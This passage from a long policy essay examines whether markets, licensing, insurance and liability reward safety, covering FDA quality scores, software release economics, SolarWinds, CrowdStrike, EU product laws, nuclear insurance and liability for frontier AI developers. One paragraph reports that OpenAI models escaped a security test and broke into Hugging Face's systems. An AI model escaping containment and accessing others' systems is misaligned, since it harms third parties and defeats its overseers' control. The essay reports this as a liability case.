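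The FDA assessed nine volunteer plants in 2024, and Twum published the scores without naming the plants. Average scores across five areas ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 out of 5, so the plants appear to have real differences that buyers could reward. The method still needed work, because assessors sometimes scored the same answers differently.

But buyers can't use these scores. Each plant receives its own scores and a list of possible improvements. In 2022, the FDA was still planning a rating system that would inform purchasers, according to OEM Magazine's *FDA Releases White Paper on Quality Management Maturity*. A year later, FDA's *CDER's Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Program* (2023) promised participants that any comparison with other plants would be anonymous. It also said that the programme was voluntary and did not rate individual drugs.

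A second group of plants went through the assessment between September 2025 and April 2026. In February 2026, the FDA invited volunteers for a third group of up to nine plants (Federal Register, 2026). The agency's web page, *CDER Quality Management Maturity*, still called the assessment a prototype in November 2026. There is no sign that any purchasing group has used a score to choose a supplier or pay a higher price.

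The FDA keeps its inspectors off the assessment teams so that plant staff can talk openly about weaknesses. Keeping the scores secret serves the same purpose, because staff would probably say less if a low score could lose the plant a contract. But secrecy also leaves plants that score well with nothing to show their customers. Citeline's *Quality Management Maturity Scheme Questioned As US FDA Seeks Testers* reported that industry groups have also questioned the programme's direction and pointed to newer ways of predicting quality.

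Ratings would have to reach the people who choose the manufacturer. Wosińska, now at the Brookings Institution, warned the Senate in October 2025 that giving quality information to consumers doesn't suit this market because they rarely make that choice. She favours changing the incentives of the organisations that buy the drugs, as Brookings's *When cheap becomes fragile* explains.

In July 2025 the FDA published a white paper arguing that manufacturers who invest in quality can save money through fewer defects and less waste, even if buyers never notice the improvement (FDA, 2025). Claud and Schwartz (2025), in *CDER White Paper Promotes FDA's View of the Benefits of Investing*, report the paper's claims that targeted investments can cut defects by more than half and waste by 75%. They object that these figures rest heavily on case studies and that the FDA's model leaves out the complexities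 of the drug market. Some factories probably could save money this way, as some employers did after inspectors made them fix hazards. But if most could, the FDA would have less need to explain why the market fails to reward quality.

### What licensing adds

Customers can punish a drug's maker only after they learn that the drug is harmful, which may take years. Peltzman (1973) quotes 1961 testimony to a Senate committee that clever promotion could make a worthless drug look like a breakthrough. Even if doctors eventually saw through it, the company would by then have new products to sell. Viscusi gives a similar reason for licensing drugs before sale: consumers lack the expertise to judge them.

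Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mainly in Europe. The FDA kept it off the US market because its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better evidence of safety. The disaster led Congress to pass the 1962 law, which required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

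Licensing gives a company a financial reason to run trials even if no accident ever happens. Suppose the trials for a new drug cost $200m and the drug would earn $1bn before that cost. Without licensing, a company can save $200m by skipping the trials. It loses money later only if the drug harms people, someone traces the harm to the drug, and customers or courts make the company pay. With licensing, a company that skips the trials can't sell the drug and loses the whole $1bn. Its rivals face the same rule, so they can't get ahead by skipping their own trials.

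This protection has drawbacks. Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market, and he concluded that patients lost more from this than they gained from avoiding ineffective drugs. Trials before approval can also miss dangers that are rare or slow to appear. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, five years before Merck withdrew it.

A licence is also weak evidence of how a factory will perform years later. In 2022, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the FDA had not inspected 61% of foreign drug plants in the previous five years, which included the pandemic. The FDA had also tested only a sample of drugs from time to time. Roy reported that in November 2026 the agency announced it would test more prescription drugs for impurities and other dangerous faults. Testing can catch a bad batch, but a hospital can't use it to predict which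 of two factories is more likely to shut down next year.

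## Do software buyers punish insecure or faulty products?

Like hospitals buying generic drugs, companies buying software can't easily tell which product is more likely to fail, though they can compare prices and features. They also get less official help than hospitals do, because no agency plays the FDA's role for ordinary business software, and vendors can usually start selling a program whenever they like.

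### Why vendors release early

*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) argues that software companies could write more secure programs but have little reason to. It calls the attitude "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets, because customers generally reward new features, early arrival and market dominance, all of which careful testing delays.

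The pressure is greatest for platforms such as operating systems. Users benefit when more people choose the same system, because other companies then write more programs for it. A platform vendor therefore has to please outside developers, and security features can make their work harder. Anderson and Moore observed that vendors commonly ignore security while winning the market, then add too much of it later to lock customers in.

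Buyers can't reward secure products by paying more for them, because they can't tell which products are secure. Anderson and Moore compared software to the used cars in an example by the economist George Akerlof. Half the cars in a town are good and worth $2,000, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which are which. Buyers might offer the average of $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons sell. The software market may be worse, because vendors often don't know how secure their own products are.

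Some buyers wouldn't pay for security even if they could tell which products were secure. The economist Hal Varian noted in 2000 that a person might spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk, but not to stop it from using their computer to attack someone else's website.

Vendors also limit their own losses through licences that typically disclaim liability for faults or cap it at roughly what the customer paid. Anderson and Moore's example from banking suggests that liability affects security. American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a card transaction unless the bank could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could often insist that their cash machines were secure and blame the customer. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff grew careless once they knew nobody would take complaints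 seriously.

### When it pays to sell first and fix later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a vendor that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. A patch costs about the same to write however many customers receive it, whereas a carmaker pays for each car it repairs. The model therefore predicts that a software vendor with a larger market will release earlier, with more bugs, while market size makes no difference to the quality of physical goods.

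A simplified version of the reasoning shows when early release is profitable:

v·t > F/n + s·h

Here v is the monthly profit per customer, t is the number of months gained by releasing early, F is the cost of the patches, n is the number of customers, and h is the average customer's loss from the extra faults. As before, s is the share of the harm that the firm bears, which is lower when customers are locked in.

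Suppose a vendor earns $10 a month from each customer and can release its product six months early. Patches would cost the vendor $20m regardless of the number of customers, and faults would cost $200 per customer, of which the vendor would bear 10%. With 5 million customers, early release brings in $60 per customer and costs the vendor $24, for a total gain of $180m. With 400,000 customers, it costs the vendor $70 per customer, including $50 for patches, so the vendor does better to wait. The larger vendor would also do better to wait if it bore more than 28% of the cost of the faults.

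Early release can benefit customers because they get to use the product sooner. In the published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), a monopolist releases its software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. In the 2003 version, which includes a competitor, the firm offering customers more value enters earlier than a monopolist would, with a buggier product but better support. Early release is harder to defend when faults harm people who don't use the software, since earlier access doesn't benefit them.

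Competition seems to encourage quick repairs. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws that affected several vendors' products and found that vendors patched faster when more of their rivals shared the flaw. But a patch protects only customers who install it. Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the attack disabled more than 200,000 computers in May 2017.

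Software that runs on the vendor's own servers avoids that delay, and the vendor bears more of the cost of any faults. Even so, the model in *Patching the Cloud* (2015) predicts that these vendors release software earlier and with more defects, fix a smaller proportion of those defects, and still earn more than vendors whose customers run the software themselves. So a rise in s may not delay releases if the same change in technology also makes early release more profitable.

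### What investors expect a fault to cost

A security flaw can hurt both the vendor that made the software and the customer that uses it. Attackers break into the customer's systems, and the customer has to tell the public that their data was stolen. Event studies of vendors and of breached companies therefore measure different penalties.

Telang and Wattal (2007) studied 147 announcements, made between 1999 and 2004, of vulnerabilities in the products of 18 vendors. The vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average. This was a loss of roughly $860m in market value, because the sample included some very large companies. The fall was bigger for small vendors, in competitive markets, for severe flaws, and when no patch was ready. Investors evidently expected vendors to lose some business, mostly where customers could switch to a competitor.

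Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, identified 307 attacks in which hackers broke into American firms, 224 in all, from 2005 to 2017, and measured share prices for 165 of them. The shares fell by 0.8% on average over three days. When the hackers took financial information such as card numbers, the average fall was 1.1%. In the other 47 cases it was 0.2%, which could easily be chance.

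A vendor and a breached customer lose similar percentages of their value, but one flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of customers. If a thousand breached customers each lose 1% of their value and the vendor loses 0.6%, the vendor bears a tiny part of the total loss unless it is far larger than any of them. The vendor's 0.6% also partly reflects harm that never happens, because attackers may never exploit an announced flaw.

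Breached companies seem to lose more from damaged trust than from fines and repairs. Kamiya and colleagues put the total loss of market value in 75 attacks at $104bn and attributed 99% of it to something other than direct costs. That percentage is too high because they included only attacks after which the share price did poorly, and they counted direct costs as zero for the 54 attacks without cost data. Among the other 21, direct costs explained only about 7% of the loss. Sales growth after attacks with financial data loss was also about 3 percentage points lower than at similar firms, mainly at large companies and retailers, but this estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

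More recently, ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) examined 176 incidents from 2022 to 2024, each affecting at least 10,000 people, and also reports sustained losses for shareholders. Kamiya and colleagues found that the shares of breached companies' competitors fell too, by about 0.4% over three days, so a careful company can lose value because of a careless rival, as chemical companies did after Bhopal.

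### SolarWinds

In 2020, Russian intelligence hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. Its maker, SolarWinds, unwittingly sent the code to about 18,000 customers. The attackers then broke into around 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

SolarWinds' shares fell by about 40% within a week of the news of the attack in December 2020, but few customers left. The renewal rate for maintenance contracts fell from above 90% to the high 80s in 2021 and recovered to the mid-90s by 2023. Replacing a program that monitors every device on a network takes a lot of work, and customers had no proof that a rival's updates were any safer. Excluding a business that SolarWinds spun off in 2021, revenue stayed at about $720m a year from 2020 to 2022, then grew to $797m in 2024. A shift from one-off licences to subscriptions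 also held back revenue in those years, so the attack probably doesn't explain all the lost growth.

Lawsuits cost SolarWinds little. In 2022 it paid $26m to settle a shareholder claim. The SEC sued the company and its security chief in 2023 for allegedly misleading investors, but a judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the agency dropped the rest in November 2025.

Shareholders fared worse than those sums suggest. Investors who had held SolarWinds shares since before the attack were still well behind when the investment firm Turn/River Capital bought the company in April 2025 for $4.4bn, or $18.50 a share, even after counting dividends and their shares in the spun-off business. Dark Reading's *How Much Do Cyberattacks Affect Stock Price?* had described the fall in the shares as short-lived because the price was recovering four months later, but that recovery didn't last. Rising interest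 rates had hurt many software companies by the time of the sale, so it's hard to know how much of the investors' loss the attack caused.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4bn.

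CrowdStrike's shares fell by 11% that day, cutting its market value by about $9bn, and were down by more than a third two weeks later. Even the first day's fall implied that investors expected CrowdStrike to lose more than the $5.4bn its biggest American customers had lost. Very little of that expected loss occurred. The company kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers. To placate them, it gave away extra products and offered flexible terms, which it expected to reduce revenue by about $30m in each of the next two quarters, a total of roughly 1% of the $5.4bn.

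The outage mainly slowed new sales. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of a company's current subscriptions, and the amount CrowdStrike added in each autumn quarter shows the dip:

| Quarter ending 31 October | Recurring revenue added | Total recurring revenue |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | $223m | $3.15bn |
| 2024 | $153m | $4.02bn |
| 2025 | $265m | $4.92bn |
| 2026 | $419m | $6.26bn |

The last two rows come from CrowdStrike (2025) and secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. put CrowdStrike's market value at about $235bn in November 2026, nearly three times its value before the outage. That month CrowdStrike also agreed to buy Zscaler, another security company, with its own shares.

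The compensation may even have made customers less likely to leave CrowdStrike. Much of it came through Falcon Flex, a subscription that lets customers try more of CrowdStrike's products, and customers who use more of them will find it harder to leave. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributes the recent growth to customers who moved more of their security onto CrowdStrike's platform through Flex.

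The courts could still make CrowdStrike pay more. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued for more than $500m. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence, which contractual caps often don't cover. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed a separate shareholder lawsuit.

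Meanwhile, CrowdStrike's customers faced consequences from the disruption. US officials investigated Delta and have since closed the case, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. United Airlines is in a dispute with its cyber insurer, which argues that third parties have already covered the airline's losses in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

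### Europe moves some of the cost to makers

Two European Union laws aim to change these incentives. The Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Makers must design products securely, release them without known exploitable flaws, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. From 11 September 2026, makers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

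Fines can reach €15m or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with CrowdStrike's revenue of $4.8bn in its last full financial year, the maximum would be about $120m, twice what CrowdStrike expected to lose through its concessions. As with drug licensing, and unlike with a lawsuit, a maker that ignores the Act can lose access to the market even if nobody has been harmed. For most products, though, the maker assesses its own compliance.

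In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a common portal for several kinds of incident report, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would simplify reporting without changing the Act's main deadlines.

The new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for victims to sue. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including software that runs online, as a product. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that the maker was negligent, and licence terms can't exclude the maker's liability. The maker may also be liable if it fails to supply a security update that would have prevented the harm.

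Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and they can't claim for purely financial losses. It therefore wouldn't cover Delta's losses from cancelled flights or a company's cost of investigating a breach through Orion. A patient injured because a faulty update shut down hospital equipment would have a much better case. The Directive raises s for physical harm to the public but leaves most business losses to contracts.

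### How far frontier AI resembles software

AI companies can also release early and fix problems later. Most run their best models on their own servers, so a change reaches every user at once, as in *Patching the Cloud*. Buyers find a model's safety as hard to judge as that of other software. AI companies also want outside developers to build on their models, and safeguards that block legitimate requests can drive those developers away, much as security features drove developers away from early platforms.

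Customers can probably leave an AI company more easily than they could leave SolarWinds or CrowdStrike. A developer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code and rerunning some tests, although switching gets harder once a company has built its daily work around one provider's tools. Easy switching would increase the penalty for an accident that frightens customers, but it would also let them leave quickly if a careful company released its models later than its rivals. That delay would hurt the company more if first movers gained a lasting advantage.

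Repairs to AI models are less dependable than repairs to ordinary software. A programmer can often trace a fault to particular lines of code, correct them and test the result. AI developers mostly change a model's behaviour through further training or filters, which may miss some cases or cause new problems elsewhere. A company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) also can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

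Selling first and fixing later also relies on h staying small until the fix arrives. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, and nearly all customers got their systems back, though some needed days to restart their machines. But if someone uses a model to help release a dangerous virus, improving the filter the next day won't contain the virus.

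## When do insurance and liability make safety pay, and do they for frontier AI?

If someone used an AI model to help release a dangerous virus, most of the victims would never have dealt with the developer, so, like the neighbours of a chemical plant, they couldn't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. Courts could still make the developer compensate them, which would raise s, the share of the harm that the firm bears.

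How strongly liability encourages safety depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its activity causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Both rules give a firm a reason to prevent accidents, as long as victims can trace the harm to the firm, win in court and collect the money. But the firm pays only after an accident, and even a careless firm will probably go a decade without a disaster. Insurance can make it pay for the risk straight away.

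### How an insurer puts a price on safety

Before selling a policy, an insurer estimates how likely the firm is to have an accident and how much one would cost. It sets a premium that should cover the expected claims, its expenses and a profit. For a large or dangerous site, it may send engineers to inspect the equipment, then refuse cover or charge more until the firm fixes the faults they find. The policy can require precautions and leave the firm to pay the first part of any loss. After a claim, the insurer investigates what went wrong and usually raises the premium at the next renewal.

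Insurers still gain from fewer accidents after they sell a policy. Car insurers, for example, have offered safety training, monitored how customers drive and invested in better headlights, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

Suppose a firm buys $200m of liability cover and has a 1% yearly chance of a claim for the full amount. The expected claims are $2m a year, and the insurer adds 30% for expenses and profit, so the premium is $2.6m. A safety programme that costs $900,000 a year would halve the risk. If the insurer recognises the whole improvement, the premium falls by $1.3m and the programme pays for itself. If the insurer gives credit for only half of it, the premium falls by $650,000 and the programme costs the firm a net $250,000 a year.

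With the full discount, the careful firm is better off than its careless rival from the first year, even if neither has an accident for decades. Without a discount, insurance weakens a firm's reason to take care, which economists call moral hazard. An uninsured firm that could afford to pay the claim would gain from spending the $900,000, because it would cut its expected losses by $1m a year. Once the firm has insurance, that spending mostly saves the insurer money.

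### Why the discount is often too small

The simplest way to recognise a careful firm is experience rating, which means setting its premium by its own record of claims. American workers' compensation insurers use a method that looks roughly like this:

premium = base × [1 + Z·(A/E − 1)]

The base is the usual premium for a firm of that size and industry. A is the firm's actual claims over about three years, E is the claims the insurer expects from a typical firm of its kind, and Z is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the insurer gives to the firm's own record. A small firm's record is mostly luck, so its Z is low. If Z is 0.1, a firm that halves its claims gets only a 5% discount. A large employer with a Z of 0.9 would get 45%.

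Workers' compensation is probably the best case for this method, because injuries are common and insurers have records going back decades. Around 1990, the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that American workplace deaths would be roughly a fifth to a third higher without workers' compensation. Some of the apparent benefit may not be real, though, since an employer can also lower its premium by disputing claims or discouraging workers from filing them.

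Experience rating, which bases premiums on a firm's past claims, is almost useless for disasters. A firm with a 1% yearly risk has a 97% chance of a clean record over three years, and a firm with a 0.2% yearly risk has a 99.4% chance. The insurer has to examine how the firms operate to tell them apart.

Cyber insurers have struggled to do this. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that these insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and often reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts much of this criticism and attributes the problems to insurers' inability to see inside their customers' systems.

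Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more positive. Cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of premiums in claims in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3bn. They have also made some customers adopt basic protections, such as a second login step. But Trout concedes that good overall pricing doesn't show that insurers can price each customer's risk. Cyber premiums are also low, typically 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum payout. A company with $10m of cover might pay at most $50,000 a year, so even a 25% discount would save only $12,500, far less than the salary of one security engineer.

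Insurers also depend on their customers' accidents being mostly unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10m claim. It expects to pay $100m a year. If the accidents are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than $200m. If all the companies use the same AI model and a fault in it would affect them all at once, the insurer still expects to pay $100m a year on average, but it has a 1% chance each year of paying $10bn. It needs far more capital to sell the same policies and may prefer not to sell them.

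### Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause

The economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses a different problem, which arises when a firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Such a firm is called judgment-proof. Bankruptcy limits its losses to its assets, so it treats a much larger disaster as if it would cost only that amount.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131bn on hand when it filed to go public. Suppose an AI company with that much money could cause a catastrophe that does $1tn of harm, and a safety programme would cut the yearly probability from 0.2% to 0.1%. The programme would be worth $1bn a year to society. Under strict liability, it would save the company only $131m a year on average, because the company can lose no more than its $131bn.

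A negligence rule gives a somewhat stronger incentive. A company that the courts consider careful owes nothing, so adopting the programme removes its whole 0.2% risk of losing $131bn, a saving worth $262m a year. If the programme costs $500m a year, its benefit to society is twice its cost, but neither rule makes it worthwhile for the company.

The owners would also lose the business, which may be worth much more than the money, so they have a stronger reason to be careful than these figures suggest. But a disaster that did $10tn of harm would cost them no more than one that barely bankrupted the company. The victims might not even get the $131bn, because suppliers of computing power would also have claims in a bankruptcy, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy from them at roughly $800bn.

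Shavell pointed out that a judgment-proof firm also has little reason to buy full insurance, because part of the premium would protect its victims instead of its own assets. Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. Otherwise, it may make them less careful, since they no longer risk their own money.

### What the nuclear industry did

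Nuclear power had most of these problems in the 1950s. Electricity companies wouldn't build reactors without insurance, and insurers had no record of accidents to work from. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made cover compulsory and limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident.

Each American nuclear site must now carry $500m of liability insurance, bought from a pool of insurance companies called American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident's damage to the public exceeds that, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $166m per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act caps the industry's liability at the sum of these two layers, roughly $16bn. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima disaster would cost ¥13.5tn, or about $120bn. The American system would have covered about a seventh of that.

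The cap therefore leaves a lot of external harm, and the company that caused the accident would pay only a small part of the $16bn itself. The system does work well at giving companies a reason to watch one another, because a company with ten reactors could owe $1.66bn for somebody else's mistake.

The pool's engineers inspect each site, and a poor rating adds a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the safety regulator's findings and with an industry safety index that is usually private. The insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk well. According to a 1981 study, their premiums implied one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned study had estimated one every 20,000 years. A 1992 analysis of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

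After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the electricity companies also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It pays for damage to members' plants and for the electricity they have to buy while a plant is shut. The members own it, so they share the cost of each other's accidents. They can pay more to insure a plant that gets a poor evaluation from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body.

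There's good evidence that insurers can tell safer reactors from riskier ones. It's much harder to know how much their premiums improved safety, because the federal regulator also inspected every plant and could close any of them.

### Insurers back away from AI

Most business policies written before the AI boom don't mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for AI accidents they never priced into the premiums. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such policies, according to a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that Rosanes describes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, and it also employs Trout.

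Insurers are now removing this cover. In January 2026, a standard clause became available that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, which normally pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed to use AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover over an accusation alone. Some insurers have only secured the option to exclude AI. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

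The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of policy and found no cover in 90 of the 112 combinations. This count overstates the gap, because it includes pairs nobody would expect to match, such as patent disputes and employment insurance, and because policies for injury and property damage still covered AI in that comparison. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about uninsurable AI are exaggerated and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber risk. But Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk data to insurers, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that exclusions were still spreading faster than new cover as of November 2026.

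Losing insurance gives a company more reason to prevent claims if it can afford to pay them itself, as in the example of the $200m policy. But the exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI, while the developers control how the models behave.

Standard contracts shield developers from most of the cost. OpenAI limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic offers comparable terms. If a customer that pays $200,000 a year loses $10m because of a faulty model, OpenAI owes it at most 2% of the loss. Developers protect customers against copyright claims, but usually not against claims for injury, discrimination or cyberattacks. CSIS found that even large customers accept these terms because they have few suppliers to choose from.

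### Who prices a developer's own safety work?

Specialist insurers have started to sell cover that explicitly names AI. Armilla offers up to $25m per customer and AIUC up to $50m. Munich Re tests a model and then pays out if it performs worse than an agreed standard.

AIUC comes closest to rewarding safety directly. The team that launched it included a former Anthropic employee and a former executive of METR, an organisation that tests AI models (Fortune, 2025). To get cover, a company must meet AIUC's own safety standard, and outside testers check its AI agents every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, is one customer. The standard gives companies that sell agents a reason to make them more reliable, but an insurer can't use it to judge whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained the underlying model carefully or protected it from theft.

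No insurer is publicly known to charge a frontier developer less because of its safety practices. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300m of cover for new AI risks, but nobody has published the premium or the conditions. Insurers also lack the information they would need to offer such a discount. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers must "price uncertainty rather than risk" because developers restrict their most powerful models and tests no longer separate good models from better ones.

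A safety discount wouldn't change much at this scale anyway. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the maximum payout each year for catastrophic AI cover. Suppose OpenAI pays 10%, or $30m a year. A 25% discount for being safer would save it $7.5m. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 at $16.3bn, which is about $90m a day. A discount of that size would equal about two hours of revenue, so it wouldn't make up for delaying a model by one day if the delay lost much of that day's sales.

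Some companies set up a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this. A captive can make a large loss easier to manage, but it gives the company no independent inspector and leaves the risk with the same owners.

### Everyday harms

Lawsuits do more than insurance to make developers pay for ordinary harms. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to authors whose books it had copied. Insurance didn't cover the whole amount, according to the company's prospectus (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), so Anthropic bore a large part of the cost itself. But the settlement concerned where Anthropic got its training data, so it gives other developers little reason to make their models safer.

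Lawsuits over how AI models harm people are newer. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI. In a similar case against Character.AI, a Florida judge ruled in 2025 that the family could treat the chatbot app as a product, which makes it easier to claim that its design was defective. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026. A business is suing Google for $110m, alleging that Google's AI search summaries defamed it. Companies that build AI into their products can also be sued, as Workday has been by job applicants who allege discrimination in a case about its hiring software.

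Insurers may refuse to pay if a court blames a company's deliberate design choices. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers didn't have to defend it against thousands of claims that its apps were addictive. If courts treat claims about AI models the same way, developers will pay more of these costs themselves.

Victims who have no contract with the company that harmed them can have more trouble getting compensation. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of what the models had done and $100m worth of computing power to help defend against such attacks. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote about the incident in September.

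The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system caused their loss, but withdrew it in 2025. Claimants now rely on national law and the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software. As in America, copyright owners have been among the first to win. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics, though the ruling was open to appeal.

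Several American states are trying to link liability to safety checks. Connecticut will license up to five independent organisations to check AI systems from July 2027, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence in court. An Ohio bill would go further by requiring courts to presume that a verified company isn't liable for the risks its verifier checked. This resembles an insurance discount, because a company that proves it is careful expects to pay less. It also weakens the incentive to do anything beyond the check. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks once chose the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds. CSIS thinks licensing would prevent the worst of this, but its report received funding from Fathom, the organisation that developed the idea.

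The largest developers, then, can pay for everyday harms and have some reason to avoid being sued. Trout doubted in 2025 that most AI start-ups could survive a sudden $20bn liability, but Anthropic now has several times that amount. The incentive is still modest, because at its revenue in the first half of 2026 Anthropic would take in the $1.5bn it owes authors in about 17 days, and most claims are far smaller. The incentive is weakest where contracts cap what the developer owes or victims can't show which model caused the harm.

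### Catastrophe

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted by Nolan, 2026, in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have legal reasons to mention every risk in a prospectus, but the insurance industry's own figures support this one. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20bn of cover, even for familiar risks, and that all American property and liability insurers together have a capital surplus of around $1.1tn. An accident on the scale of the $1tn example would use up nearly all of that surplus.

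Ordinary policies also exclude some of the most likely causes of such a disaster, including acts of war and the failure of critical infrastructure. A frontier developer therefore pays no yearly premium for its share of catastrophic risk, and if the disaster happens, bankruptcy limits what it pays.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Trout proposes a version for only the few most advanced developers. Each would need at least $2bn of cover for specific catastrophes, and the policy couldn't exclude attacks on infrastructure or biological weapons. Developers also couldn't use a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures. Insurers would probably refuse to sell that much cover, so Trout wants developers to form a mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's. If they didn't, the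 government could force insurance companies to create a pool.

If the premium were 10% of the maximum payout, $2bn of cover would cost a developer $200m a year, and a 25% discount for good safety would save it $50m. That could pay for a large safety team. But $2bn is only 0.2% of the harm from a $1tn catastrophe, so the insurer would have little reason to care about the rest. AIUC's industry study suggested adding a shared fund in the low tens of billions. A $30bn fund would raise the total cover to about 3% of the harm.

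Compulsory insurance would therefore work mainly through the insurer's inspections and conditions. Trout argues that precautions against insurable disasters should also make worse ones less likely. This is plausible for measures such as protecting a model from theft, which could prevent both small and enormous accidents. It is less convincing for dangers that appear only in more capable models, since a smaller accident might never reveal them. The insurer would also have to hire people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the companies it would inspect.

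CSIS doubts that the nuclear system would transfer easily to AI, because inspectors know where every reactor is, while millions of businesses use AI models in different ways. This objection applies more to insuring those businesses than to Trout's plan, which would cover only a handful of developers. None of the American laws and bills that CSIS describes would require developers to buy catastrophe insurance.

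*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes another way to make developers pay in advance. When a smaller accident shows that a company was also risking a disaster too large to compensate, a court would add punitive damages for that risk. Suppose a developer has a 10% yearly chance of an accident that does $50m of harm and a 0.01% chance of one that does $1tn. The larger accident accounts for $100m of expected harm a year. If a court charged the developer an extra $1bn after each smaller accident, the developer would pay that $100m a year on average, while it still had the money.

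American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. An award of $1bn for $50m of harm would be 20 times the compensation. Judges would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, with no more data than the insurers who decline to cover it.

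## When can a reputation for safety earn its cost, and can AI buyers see safety?

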